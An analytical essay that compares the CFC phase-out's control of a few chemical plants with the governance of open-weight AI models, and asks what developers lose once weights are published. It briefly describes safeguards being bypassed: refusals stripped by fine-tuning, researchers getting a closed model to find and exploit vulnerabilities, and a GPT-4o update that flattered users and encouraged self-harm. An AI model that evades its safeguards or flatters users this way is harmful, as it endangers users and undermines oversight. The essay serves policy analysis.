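# Open-weight AI models and the missing factory: what the CFC phase-out can and cannot teach

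## The argument and the terms it uses

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. The gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first limited how much CFC each country could produce and use. Over the following decades they tightened it until production had almost stopped. CFCs came from a small number of chemical plants, and a government could measure a plant's output, cap it and finally shut the plant. The plant was a control point, meaning a place or an actor in the chain from production to use where regulators can enforce a rule.

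Advanced AI also comes from a small number of producers, and some people who want governments to restrain it have looked to the ozone treaty for a precedent. But some AI developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, copy and pass on without a factory. Many people conclude that the small number of developers no longer matters for governance. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on several claims about the history of CFCs, computer hardware and the AI industry, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

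### What a published model is

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers fixed in advance, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. These fixed numbers are the model's weights. They hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

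Training is the process that finds the weights, which start out random. The computer runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words, and later rounds of training reward good answers to questions and successful work on tasks. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Barnett estimates that training a model at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the same model afterwards.

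Developers distribute models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only as a hosted service, in which users send requests over the internet and the developer's computers send back answers. The developer can read the requests, block some of them, suspend an account or take the model offline. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on whatever machine they choose. In early 2025 the American company OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability at writing software, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight.

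"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many AI developers who call a release open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but not recreate it from scratch. The weights matter most for governance because they are what a person needs to run or repurpose a model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone who already has the files. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

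Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It adjusts the weights in small steps, as the original training did, but uses far less data and costs a small fraction as much. It can make a model better at legal drafting, change its manner, or change what it will refuse to do. Trained refusals are one of the main safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers also filter what goes into and comes out of the model and monitor how people use it. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained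 refusals, which fine-tuning can alter.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against relying on the small number of developers runs as follows.

1. The CFC phase-out worked by acting on a small number of plants.
2. People can copy published weights without a plant, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor keep them safe.
3. People can run published weights without any facility that a government could close.
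4. Open-weight models are so close to the best closed models that restraining the closed ones achieves little.
5. Governments cannot stop further releases by acting on a few developers.

Therefore concentration among developers no longer gives governments a handle on advanced AI.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and it explains why anyone would expect concentration to help. If it were wrong, the comparison with CFCs would lose its point, but the claims about AI could still hold. Premises 2 and 3 concern the stock of models, meaning those that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues express the idea behind premise 2 when they write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Under premise 3, a government that could not recall the files also could not fall back on controlling the machines that run them, as it might have controlled refrigerators if it had failed to control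 the gas.

Premise 4 connects the stock to the frontier. It depends on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. If the lag is short (most estimates put it in months), a government that holds back the leading closed developers only briefly limits what the public can obtain. People usually state the premise without specifying how short the lag must be, which depends on what the government wanted the time for.

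Premise 5 concerns the flow of future releases, and the conclusion depends on it more than a first reading suggests. Even if premises 2 and 3 are correct and every model now in circulation is beyond anyone's control, it may be that only a handful of organisations can train the next, more capable model, and that a rule binding them would determine whether its weights become public. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to show that the organisations able and willing to publish such a model are too numerous to regulate, or are beyond the reach of any government or group of governments that would want to act. "Few developers" can therefore mean few at the frontier or few capable of the next significant release, and these numbers may differ.

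Some people accept much of premises 2 and 3 but not the conclusion. Özcan and colleagues want developers to justify each degree of openness by demonstrating safety before release, which would be pointless if rules on developers could have no effect. Barnett thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, but that governments can still prevent one if they act soon.

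### Who has compared AI with the ozone treaty

Both of the obvious lessons from the CFC case appear in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2024, on the anniversary of the treaty's signing, Tom Dlal posted a note calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter replied that people misread the treaty as an encouraging sign for harder problems such as climate change and AI. The commenter called CFCs "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was heavily concentrated, with very few plants, and had an easy technical substitute. Another commenter saw concentration as grounds for hope, arguing that AI was also heavily concentrated, with "a handful of labs" at the frontier, all in one country, and that pausing them for a little while would not be that hard.

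The two comments conflict less than they seem to. If industry concentration helped make CFCs easy to phase out, and AI is concentrated too, then AI shares that advantage, but it may lack a substitute. The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes an account that attributes most of the world's CFC production in the early 1980s to eighteen companies. DuPont made about a quarter of the total, yet CFCs brought in only 3% of its sales, and it stood to gain from selling the replacements. A commenter on the post called the CFC ban the most hopeful precedent for AI, but added that manufacturers could replace CFCs at a reasonable profit and nobody has a comparable replacement for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly ties the treaty's success to conditions that included scientific consensus and identifiable alternative technologies, and adds that AI moves faster and involves more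 diverse actors.

Scher (2025) also cites the CFC ban as a precedent in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict AI research. Scher offered the ban as evidence that governments have done similar things before, but warned that this did not mean it would be easy. He drew hope from the small number of chip factories, estimating speculatively that about three in the world make all the processor components for AI chips. As a reason for caution, he compared a CFC market of around $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of the shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. That ratio of 400 overstates the gap because it compares a market with a company's share value. Scher's own rough estimate, that the AI industry is one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or about thirty times, still implies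 a large difference in what producers stand to lose.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws a narrower lesson from the ozone treaties by examining their withdrawal clauses. A state may leave only after four years, and none ever has. This lesson is about how to write a treaty, so it would hold regardless of how many producers the industry had.

In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the hosts imagined "a Montreal Protocol for AI". Their guest Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, was more doubtful. She recalled that maybe a dozen companies made CFCs worldwide, and that they were powerful but didn't earn enough from CFCs to make a long fight worthwhile. She did not expect AI companies to reason that way, given how much money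 they expect to make. She proposed judging any technology by how hard it is to undo a mistake. CFCs do badly on this test because they stay in the atmosphere for a long time. The test applies directly to published weights, which persist because people copy them and, unlike CFCs, will not eventually break down chemically.

### Three purposes a government might have

Whether the government can still exert control through developers depends on what it wants to achieve. People in this debate tend to conflate three aims, and the argument may hold for one but fail for another.

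One aim is to prevent the misuse of capabilities that developers have already published. The worry is that someone will download an existing model, strip out its refusals and use it to plan a cyberattack or get help with a pathogen. These models are the stock, so premises 2 and 3 bear most heavily on this aim. A rule for the original developer would come after the models had been released.

A government might instead want to delay or limit models more capable than any now available, which it could do without controlling existing ones. Under the regime Barnett considers, states would prohibit training above a threshold of computing power and gather AI chips into monitored data centres, but let people keep running today's models freely, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. He insists on acting before training because he doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals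 that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even one it had never released. The ozone negotiators had more room for error because they could still do a great deal of good after decades of CFC production. The relevant premises for limiting future models are 4 and 5. Even partial success would be worth something, since a year's delay in the spread of a dangerous capability could give defenders time to prepare.

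The remaining aim is to oversee how developers test a model inside their own companies, how well they guard its weights against theft, and what they use it for before releasing it. A model can be dangerous before its release, and Barnett is especially concerned about models that could automate AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. Some means of oversight already exist. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. Inspectors have fewer data centres to check when there are few such companies, and downloads of already released models do not add to that number.

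## How the CFC phase-out capped, closed and inspected factories

Premise 1, that the CFC phase-out worked by acting on a small number of plants, is mostly true. Governments limited how much gas each producer could make, and later, plant owners in Russia and China were paid to disable their equipment permanently. Closure was harder to arrange than a limit but mattered more, because a plant that is only running slowly can speed up again. Neither measure affected the CFCs that people had already bought. Some years after China's last legal plants shut, someone there very probably started making CFC-11 again in secret.

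### What the treaty counts

The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, which each country calculates once a year. *Article 1*, from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that administers the treaty), defines production as the amount of a controlled substance that a country's factories make, minus what approved technologies destroy and what chemical companies use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

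Before adding different substances together, a country multiplies the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential. This number compares the damage from a tonne of the substance with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11, so CFC-11 itself scores 1. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, also scores 1, and the cleaning solvent CFC-113 scores 0.8. If $w$ is the weight of a substance, $M$ the amount made, $D$ the amount destroyed, $F$ the amount used as feedstock, $I$ imports and $E$ exports, then

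$$P = \sum w\,(M - D - F), \qquad C = P + \sum w\,(I - E).$$

Suppose a country's factories make 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year. An approved incinerator destroys 1,000 tonnes of the CFC-12, and a plastics company converts 2,000 tonnes of the CFC-113 into other chemicals. Production is then 1.0 × 9,000 + 0.8 × 3,000, or 11,400 weighted tonnes. If traders also import 500 tonnes of CFC-12 and export 3,000, consumption is 11,400 + 500 − 3,000, or 8,900 weighted tonnes. The exports lower the country's consumption but not its production, so a producer cannot avoid a production limit by selling abroad.

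If a repair firm recovers 600 tonnes of CFC-12 from scrapped refrigerators and sells it again, the country's production and consumption totals don't change, because recycled gas doesn't count as production. Gas inside a finished product is not a controlled substance under the treaty, so a country can import a shipload of refrigerators without adding to its consumption. No one has to estimate how much gas escapes into the air. The treaty counts a tonne of CFC-12 as "consumed" in the year it leaves the factory or comes through customs, even if it then sits in a warehouse for ten years.

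This way of measuring consumption is odd but practical. A ministry can check customs records and the accounts of a few chemical plants. To limit emissions directly, it would have to track every refrigerator, spray can and foam panel in the country.

Governments added the feedstock deduction later; the original definition of 1987, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, did not contain it. Reimann (2026) traces the exemption to assessments from just before the phase-out of CFC-11 and CFC-12, when experts expected emissions from feedstock to be negligible and to decline. These emissions, which come from legal factories whose output the treaty does not count, did not stay negligible. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, Reimann's team now projects that 3.6% of the feedstock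 produced between 2024 and 2100 will escape, about seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5%, and that this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

### A quota for each producer

A national limit does not set how much each plant can make, so governments had to divide it among producers. There were so few producers that this was not a large administrative task.

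In the United States, four companies held the allowances to produce the five main CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency gave each company a baseline allowance for the CFCs it made in 1986. *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, still lists these allowances. Allied-Signal, DuPont, Elf Atochem and LaRoche shared the allowances for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Only DuPont and Allied-Signal had allowances for CFC-113, and only DuPont had one for CFC-115. The allowances for the five main CFCs total about 329,000 tonnes a year, and DuPont held half of that.

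A company used up its allowances as it produced or imported. A 1995 US federal rule, available on govinfo, also let companies trade allowances with each other and, with some restrictions, across borders. The treaty has a similar provision for countries, called industrial rationalization, which lets one country transfer part of its permitted production to another, for instance when closures leave a shortage. Both rules let the remaining production move into fewer plants while the total stays under control.

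Russia went further and set a separate quota for each producer from 1996, reducing the quotas every year. The Russian figures are unusually detailed and show the limits of a quota.

### Seven Russian enterprises

As an industrialised country, Russia was supposed to stop making CFCs by 1996. In May 1995 its government told the other parties that it could not, and asked for four more years. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), a progress report and funding proposal, contains the plan that followed, which the Bank called the Special Initiative.

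Output had already collapsed. Russian factories made about 118,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1990, 66,500 in 1992 and 15,900 in 1997. The World Bank attributed the fall mainly to the general decline of Russian industry after the end of the Soviet Union, and only partly to environmental policy. But the factories were still standing, and seven enterprises had a combined capacity of about 140,000 tonnes a year.

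| Enterprise | Annual capacity (tonnes) | Made in 1997 | Quota for 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimprom, Volgograd | 42,000 | 7,266 | 6,000 |
| Halogen, Perm | 30,300 | 3,107 | 7,300 |
| Altaichimprom, Slavgorod | 30,000 | 384 | 1,000 |
| Kaustik, Volgograd | 30,000 | 4,300 | 4,000 |
| Kirovo-Chepetsk Chemical Kombinat | 6,830 | 415 (CFC-113 only) | 1,000 (CFC-113 only) |
| Redkino Test Factory | 200 | 75 | 90 |
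| Applied Chemistry, St Petersburg | 130 | recycling only | none listed |

Altaichimprom, in southern Siberia, was working at just over 1% of its capacity because it lacked customers. Its quota of 1,000 tonnes was more than twice what it made, so the quota was not limiting production. The complex could have made 30,000 tonnes a year, nearly twice what the whole country produced in 1997. Had demand returned, only the quota would have prevented this, and regulators relaxed quotas under pressure. Both Volgograd plants exceeded theirs that year, with special permission from the environment committee to draw on a federal reserve.

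Capacity on this scale worried people outside Russia too. The World Bank put Russia's share at 47% of CFC capacity outside the industrialised countries that had complied with the treaty, with China next at 28%. (*Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, a report on the closure by the trade news site edie, gives Russia half of the world's capacity and omits that qualification.) Western governments had also complained about smuggled gas of Russian origin.

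The plan was to buy out the capacity for US$27 million. Ten governments promised about $19 million, with the United States promising the most, $6 million. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, was to supply the rest. Of the total, $24.7 million would go to the seven enterprises as compensation, and the remaining $2.3 million would cover technical assistance, the Russian agency running the project, and the Bank's supervision. An owner could scrap the equipment, use it for another product, or convert it to make substitutes, as long as it could never again make the controlled substances.

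An earlier draft had split the compensation into three instalments of 25%, 65% and 10%. At a meeting in Moscow on 7 October 1998, the donors, the enterprises and the Russian government agreed on two instalments instead. The enterprises would get 30% once all seven had signed agreements that the Bank accepted, and 70% once independent inspectors had verified that all seven had closed. A plant that closed on time would still have to wait for most of its money if another closed late, so each enterprise had a reason to want the others to finish, and no enterprise could expect the others to close and be paid in full while it stayed open and took their customers.

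An enterprise that failed to close, or that started up again, would have to return its grant. The Russian state would have to repay what the donors had disbursed if production resumed anywhere in the country, even at a plant that had never been part of the deal. The government also had to ban production by law before any money was paid. It did so in Resolution 490 of 5 May 1999, which allowed production after 1 July 2000 only for feedstock and for the essential uses that the treaty exempts, and banned building new facilities from the same date.

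### How to check that a chemical plant is closed

A chemical plant can look closed when its valves are shut and its staff have gone home, but a competent crew could have it running again in a few weeks. The verification scheme was meant to address this, and it started with a description written while the plant still worked.

Each enterprise had to document its process, flow sheets and material balances (how much of each ingredient goes in and each product comes out). It listed its main equipment with dimensions, materials and, where possible, serial numbers. It also handed over an inventory of spare parts, the names of its equipment suppliers and its production records for every year since 1990. It used this information to draw up a closure plan stating whether the crew would destroy each critical item, store it, move it to another site, or disable it and leave it in place. Three experts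 chosen by the donors reviewed the plans under an independent chairman.

After closure an outside consultant would visit and compare the site with the plan. The World Bank gave examples of what the inspectors might do:

- sample the storage tanks and check that the vapour pressure matched the supposed contents;
- search the rail tank cars and lorries on the site for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the main ingredients of CFC-11 and CFC-12;
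- compare production records with deliveries of raw material and outgoing shipments;
- check the blind flanges, solid plates bolted across the open end of a pipe, for signs that anyone had removed them;
- examine the wreckage of destroyed equipment, and look at any equipment now in use elsewhere.

They would also interview employees, including people in purchasing and accounts, and check the old production area for signs of recent changes. Some visits would be unannounced. Monitoring was to last five years after closure.

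None of these checks is conclusive alone, because an operator can refit a flange or clean out a tank. But a plant secretly making CFC-12 has to bring in hydrogen fluoride and ship out the product by the tonne. To hide quantities that large from an inspector, the operator would have to falsify the purchasing records, shipping records and accounts so that they all agree.

The parties agreed to all this before any of the plants had shut, and there is less public evidence that they carried it out. edie reported that the World Bank had confirmed the closure of the facilities and that the seven companies had received $17.3 million, which matches the 70% instalment to the nearest $100,000. The Bank would continue monitoring the sites for five years. Inspectors could visit the seven enterprises on the list, but the scheme gave them no way to find any that were not on it. The only protection against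 unlisted enterprises was the state's promise to repay.

Acting on the seven sites was cheaper per kilogram than persuading their customers to change, as one would expect if it helps to have production concentrated in a few places. The World Bank calculated that closure would cost less than 20 US cents per kilogram of annual capacity, or 63 cents per kilogram of 1995 output. These figures somewhat understate the cost, since most of the capacity was idle and output had fallen a long way since 1995. Dividing the same $27 million by 1997 output gives about $1.70 per kilogram. In the grants the Bank was making to Russian CFC users at the same time, the figure was $2.20 per kilogram at an aerosol factory in Novosibirsk and $19.73 at an aerospace works in Moscow that used CFC-113 to clean metal parts.

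### China's last six plants

China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12% a year from 1986 to 1997. By then it was the world's largest producer and consumer of them, making about 95,800 tonnes a year. The enterprises were scattered across the country, and production was becoming more profitable, whereas in Russia it had been dying out.

World Bank (2014) describes how the approach changed. Three projects the Bank approved between 1993 and 1995 paid individual companies to convert or close. That was slow and costly, and it gave the government no control over the national total, presumably because one company could expand while another was converting. The fourth project, which ran from 1997 to 2013, covered whole sectors at a time. Each year enterprises bid by stating how much they would phase out and at what cost. Those with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts, and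 payment depended on performance.

China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline for developing countries. The treaty's Multilateral Fund paid $440 million for the fourth project. This sum is not comparable with Russia's $27 million, because it covered ten sectors, including fire-fighting chemicals, foams and car air conditioning, and only some of it went to CFC producers.

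### The rise in CFC-11 after 2012

After a plant closes, people still know how to build another. The chemistry of CFC-11 is decades old and anyone can look it up, its ingredients have other industrial uses, and producers who stay out of the official records are not given quotas.

The first sign of trouble was that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly after 2012 than predicted for a gas no longer in production. Scientists calculated that worldwide emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Global averages could not show where the extra gas was coming from.

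Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the increase with two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations measure the air frequently. They record the background concentration when clean air arrives from the ocean, and a peak when the wind has crossed a source. The researchers could learn little from a single peak, so they combined several years of readings. They used computer models of the weather to work out where the air behind each reading had been, then looked for the pattern of emissions on the ground that best reproduced the whole series of peaks.

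They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough to detect a regional source. They thought new production was the likely cause.

Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, checked the result with different samples and a different calculation. They collected 135 canisters of air on the coast of Taiwan over five springs, when the wind tends to blow from the continent, and flew them to England for analysis. The CFC-11 readings correlated with the share of air that had passed over East China (0.495, compared with less than 0.3 for every other region).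 They then used the ratio of CFC-11 to other industrial gases whose Chinese emissions were already known to estimate that CFC-11 emissions had increased by 7 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year. The margin is wide, and part of the comparison rests on earlier studies that used different methods, but the figure matches the one they were checking.

Emissions of this size imply even greater production, because CFC-11 makes the bubbles in insulating foam and most of it stays in them. Adcock and colleagues put the share that escapes during foaming at about 4% for appliance foam and up to 25% for sprayed foam. If all of the extra 7,000 tonnes had escaped from spraying foam, at the 25% rate, production would have been about 28,000 tonnes a year. This estimate is crude, and losses at the factory would lower it, but one plant the size of Altaichimprom could have supplied that much.

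Measurements from Gosan and Hateruma showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes in 2019, a little below the level of 2008–2012. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride had dropped a year or two earlier, which fits with the secret producers shutting down in 2017 or 2018. The episode does not seem to have substantially delayed the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities and industry acted on them.

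Illicit CFC-11 production went on at an industrial scale for about five years in a country that had closed all its legal plants under international supervision. The reports that governments filed with the secretariat did not reveal it, but emissions did. Anyone who makes and uses CFC-11 in quantity releases some of it, and scientists can trace it roughly to particular provinces with measurements from two stations several hundred kilometres away.

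The network still has few stations in some regions, especially in the global South. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed adding stations there but could not agree on terms for the host countries. They also failed to agree on new tools against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat reports another gap between official figures and atmospheric measurements, this time for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and says the parties have asked the treaty's scientists for further analysis.

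### The gas already sold

When the plants closed, a great deal of CFC remained in refrigerators, air conditioners and the walls of buildings. Ozone scientists call this the "bank", meaning gas that has been made but has not yet reached the air. The Protocol did not require its recall. The accounting rules imply that a CFC inside a finished product is no longer counted and that its owner may go on using it.

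The Russian government gave the large producers extra quotas for 1999 so that they could stockpile CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 to sell after closure. The World Bank expected demand of 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes a year to persist beyond 2000, about 80% of it for CFC-12 to top up existing refrigeration equipment. It thought meeting this demand from a regulated reserve was better than cutting off supply.

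Cooling Post, a trade publication, reported a study by American and European scientists that estimated the contribution of the world's CFC banks at 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over a century, a tonne of CFC traps as much heat as 4,750 to 13,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the type, so the estimate corresponds to roughly 0.65 to 1.9 million tonnes of CFCs. The secret production in eastern China may have added up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank there by 2019, most of it presumably in new insulation.

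The gas already in the air is another stock, and it shrinks slowly because CFC-11 lasts 52 years on average. Emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and had fallen by four-fifths by the mid-2010s. Its concentration in the lower atmosphere fell by only about 14% between the early 1990s and 2018, from 270 parts per trillion to between 231 and 234.

Still, both stocks go down. Foam leaks, old refrigerators go to the scrapyard, and sunlight in the stratosphere eventually breaks up the molecules. Nobody can use the same kilogram of CFC-12 in two refrigerators at once, whereas any number of people can copy a file of published weights without using it up. People can also collect and destroy what remains of a bank, and the Kigali meeting approved one more technology for doing so. With new production close to zero, the ozone negotiators could wait for most of the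 gas they had failed to stop to break down.

### Substitutes and the demand for secret plants

A secret plant needs customers, and by the time the factories closed, most customers had alternatives to CFCs. Russia's aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbon gases, which are flammable, so much of the expense was in new filling lines and fire protection. At Arnest, one of the largest, the conversion cost $15.8 million, of which the Global Environment Facility paid $5.65 million. Workers destroyed the old filling lines, and by mid-1998 the factory had stopped using CFCs. A plastics plant at Nelidovo planned to blow its foam with carbon dioxide and butane instead of CFC-12, and expected to save about $48,000 in running costs. Once such a factory has paid for its conversion, it has little reason to buy smuggled CFCs.

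The World Bank considered these conversions necessary for the closures to last. It wanted the two timed together, and it set aside $5.8 million for small grants to repair shops and workshops that would otherwise lose their supplies. In 1999, many of these small users were only just learning that the gas would soon be scarce.

The return of illegal CFC-11 in eastern China fits the same explanation, though less firmly. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that the motive is speculative, but they report a suggestion that CFC-11 came back because demand for building insulation was growing while HCFC-141b, a substitute in foam, became harder to get. HCFC-141b also damages ozone, though less severely, and the Protocol was phasing it out too. China received a grant in 2012 to start reducing its use in foam.

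Governments could therefore stop most of the flow of new CFCs so cheaply because there were few plants, and so few people tried to restart it because substitutes were available. If a government had closed a few plants while thousands of buyers had no alternative, it would have faced illegal production like that in Shandong many times over.

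## What a developer can no longer do once weights are published

In June 2026 the US government used a single letter to do something much like closing a chemical plant, and it took about a day. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two closed models that shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic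 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The order was based on export-control law. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic considered the finding minor because less capable models could do the same, and it objected that the government had acted without a transparent legal process. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads exchanges with the model and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the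 reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers had both models back the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about serious ways around those safeguards, though some of this continued earlier cooperation.

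Russia's seven CFC enterprises took about five years to close, with compensation and a plan for inspecting every site. Anthropic's models ran only on computers that it and a few cloud companies controlled, so one instruction shut them off for every user. But Anthropic kept the weights, and the World Bank's inspectors would have classed a factory in the equivalent state as idle rather than closed. This helped the government because it could stop the use of a model on thin evidence, examine the evidence afterwards and restore the model if the worry proved exaggerated.

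Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, was one of the less capable models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If the government had been equally worried about an open-weight model, it could have told American hosting companies to stop offering it, but people who had already downloaded the files would have kept using them. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "once model weights are published, developers lose control."

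### Powers that depend on holding the weights

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release a model's host can monitor its use, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. Anthropic used or relied on nearly all of these powers in June.

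A developer has to see misuse before it has a reason to act. Anthropic requires its customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. People who run downloaded weights send the developer no such data. The companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used", according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). They can count downloads and read what people publish, but a download count doesn't show whether the user is a hospital or a fraudster.

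A developer can limit who uses a model only while it controls access to the weights. Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations several days before Fable 5 returned to the public, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer can also vet the first people who download an open-weight model, but it cannot stop them from sharing the files.

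When its new classifier was ready, Anthropic could apply it to every Fable 5 user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. A business that built a product on the model has good reason to update if the flaw harms its customers, but someone who wants the flaw will keep the old version. Developers can also ship filters with the weights, which help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone can run the model without them.

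Abuse is harder to investigate once weights are published. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. The developer can detect such an attack and cancel the customer's account. If someone does the same to downloaded weights at home, an investigator has no log to consult and has to start from whatever harm eventually comes to light. By then the model may have passed between several people in different countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

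The last power a developer loses is the power to retire a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way, whatever it later discovered.

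This part of premise 2 is true, with two qualifications. First, a company that runs an open-weight model as a hosted service, whether or not it trained the model, keeps all these powers over its own service, and many users may never use the model anywhere else. Second, a closed developer keeps them only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen model would be as impossible to recall as a published one, and would probably be more capable.

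### How copies and altered versions spread

Most published weights pass through Hugging Face, a website where developers and hobbyists post models for others to download. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Each repository is a page with its own files, and many hold variants of the same model. More than a quarter were under six months old, or about 4,000 new ones a day. Most attract little attention. After Wu and colleagues excluded recent and very small repositories, only 66,909 of the remaining 967,002 had at least two "likes" from users.

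The growth comes largely from people altering other people's models. Some fine-tune a model for a new language or a particular job. Others merge the weights of two models, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest source of such derivatives. Hugging Face's report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, attributed 151,448 derivatives on the site to Qwen and 82,506 to Google's models. People had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the year. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months, but the company presumably counts other sites as well.

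Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models altered at least twice since the original release. The original developer may not know that such a model exists, and the weights it tested before release were different.

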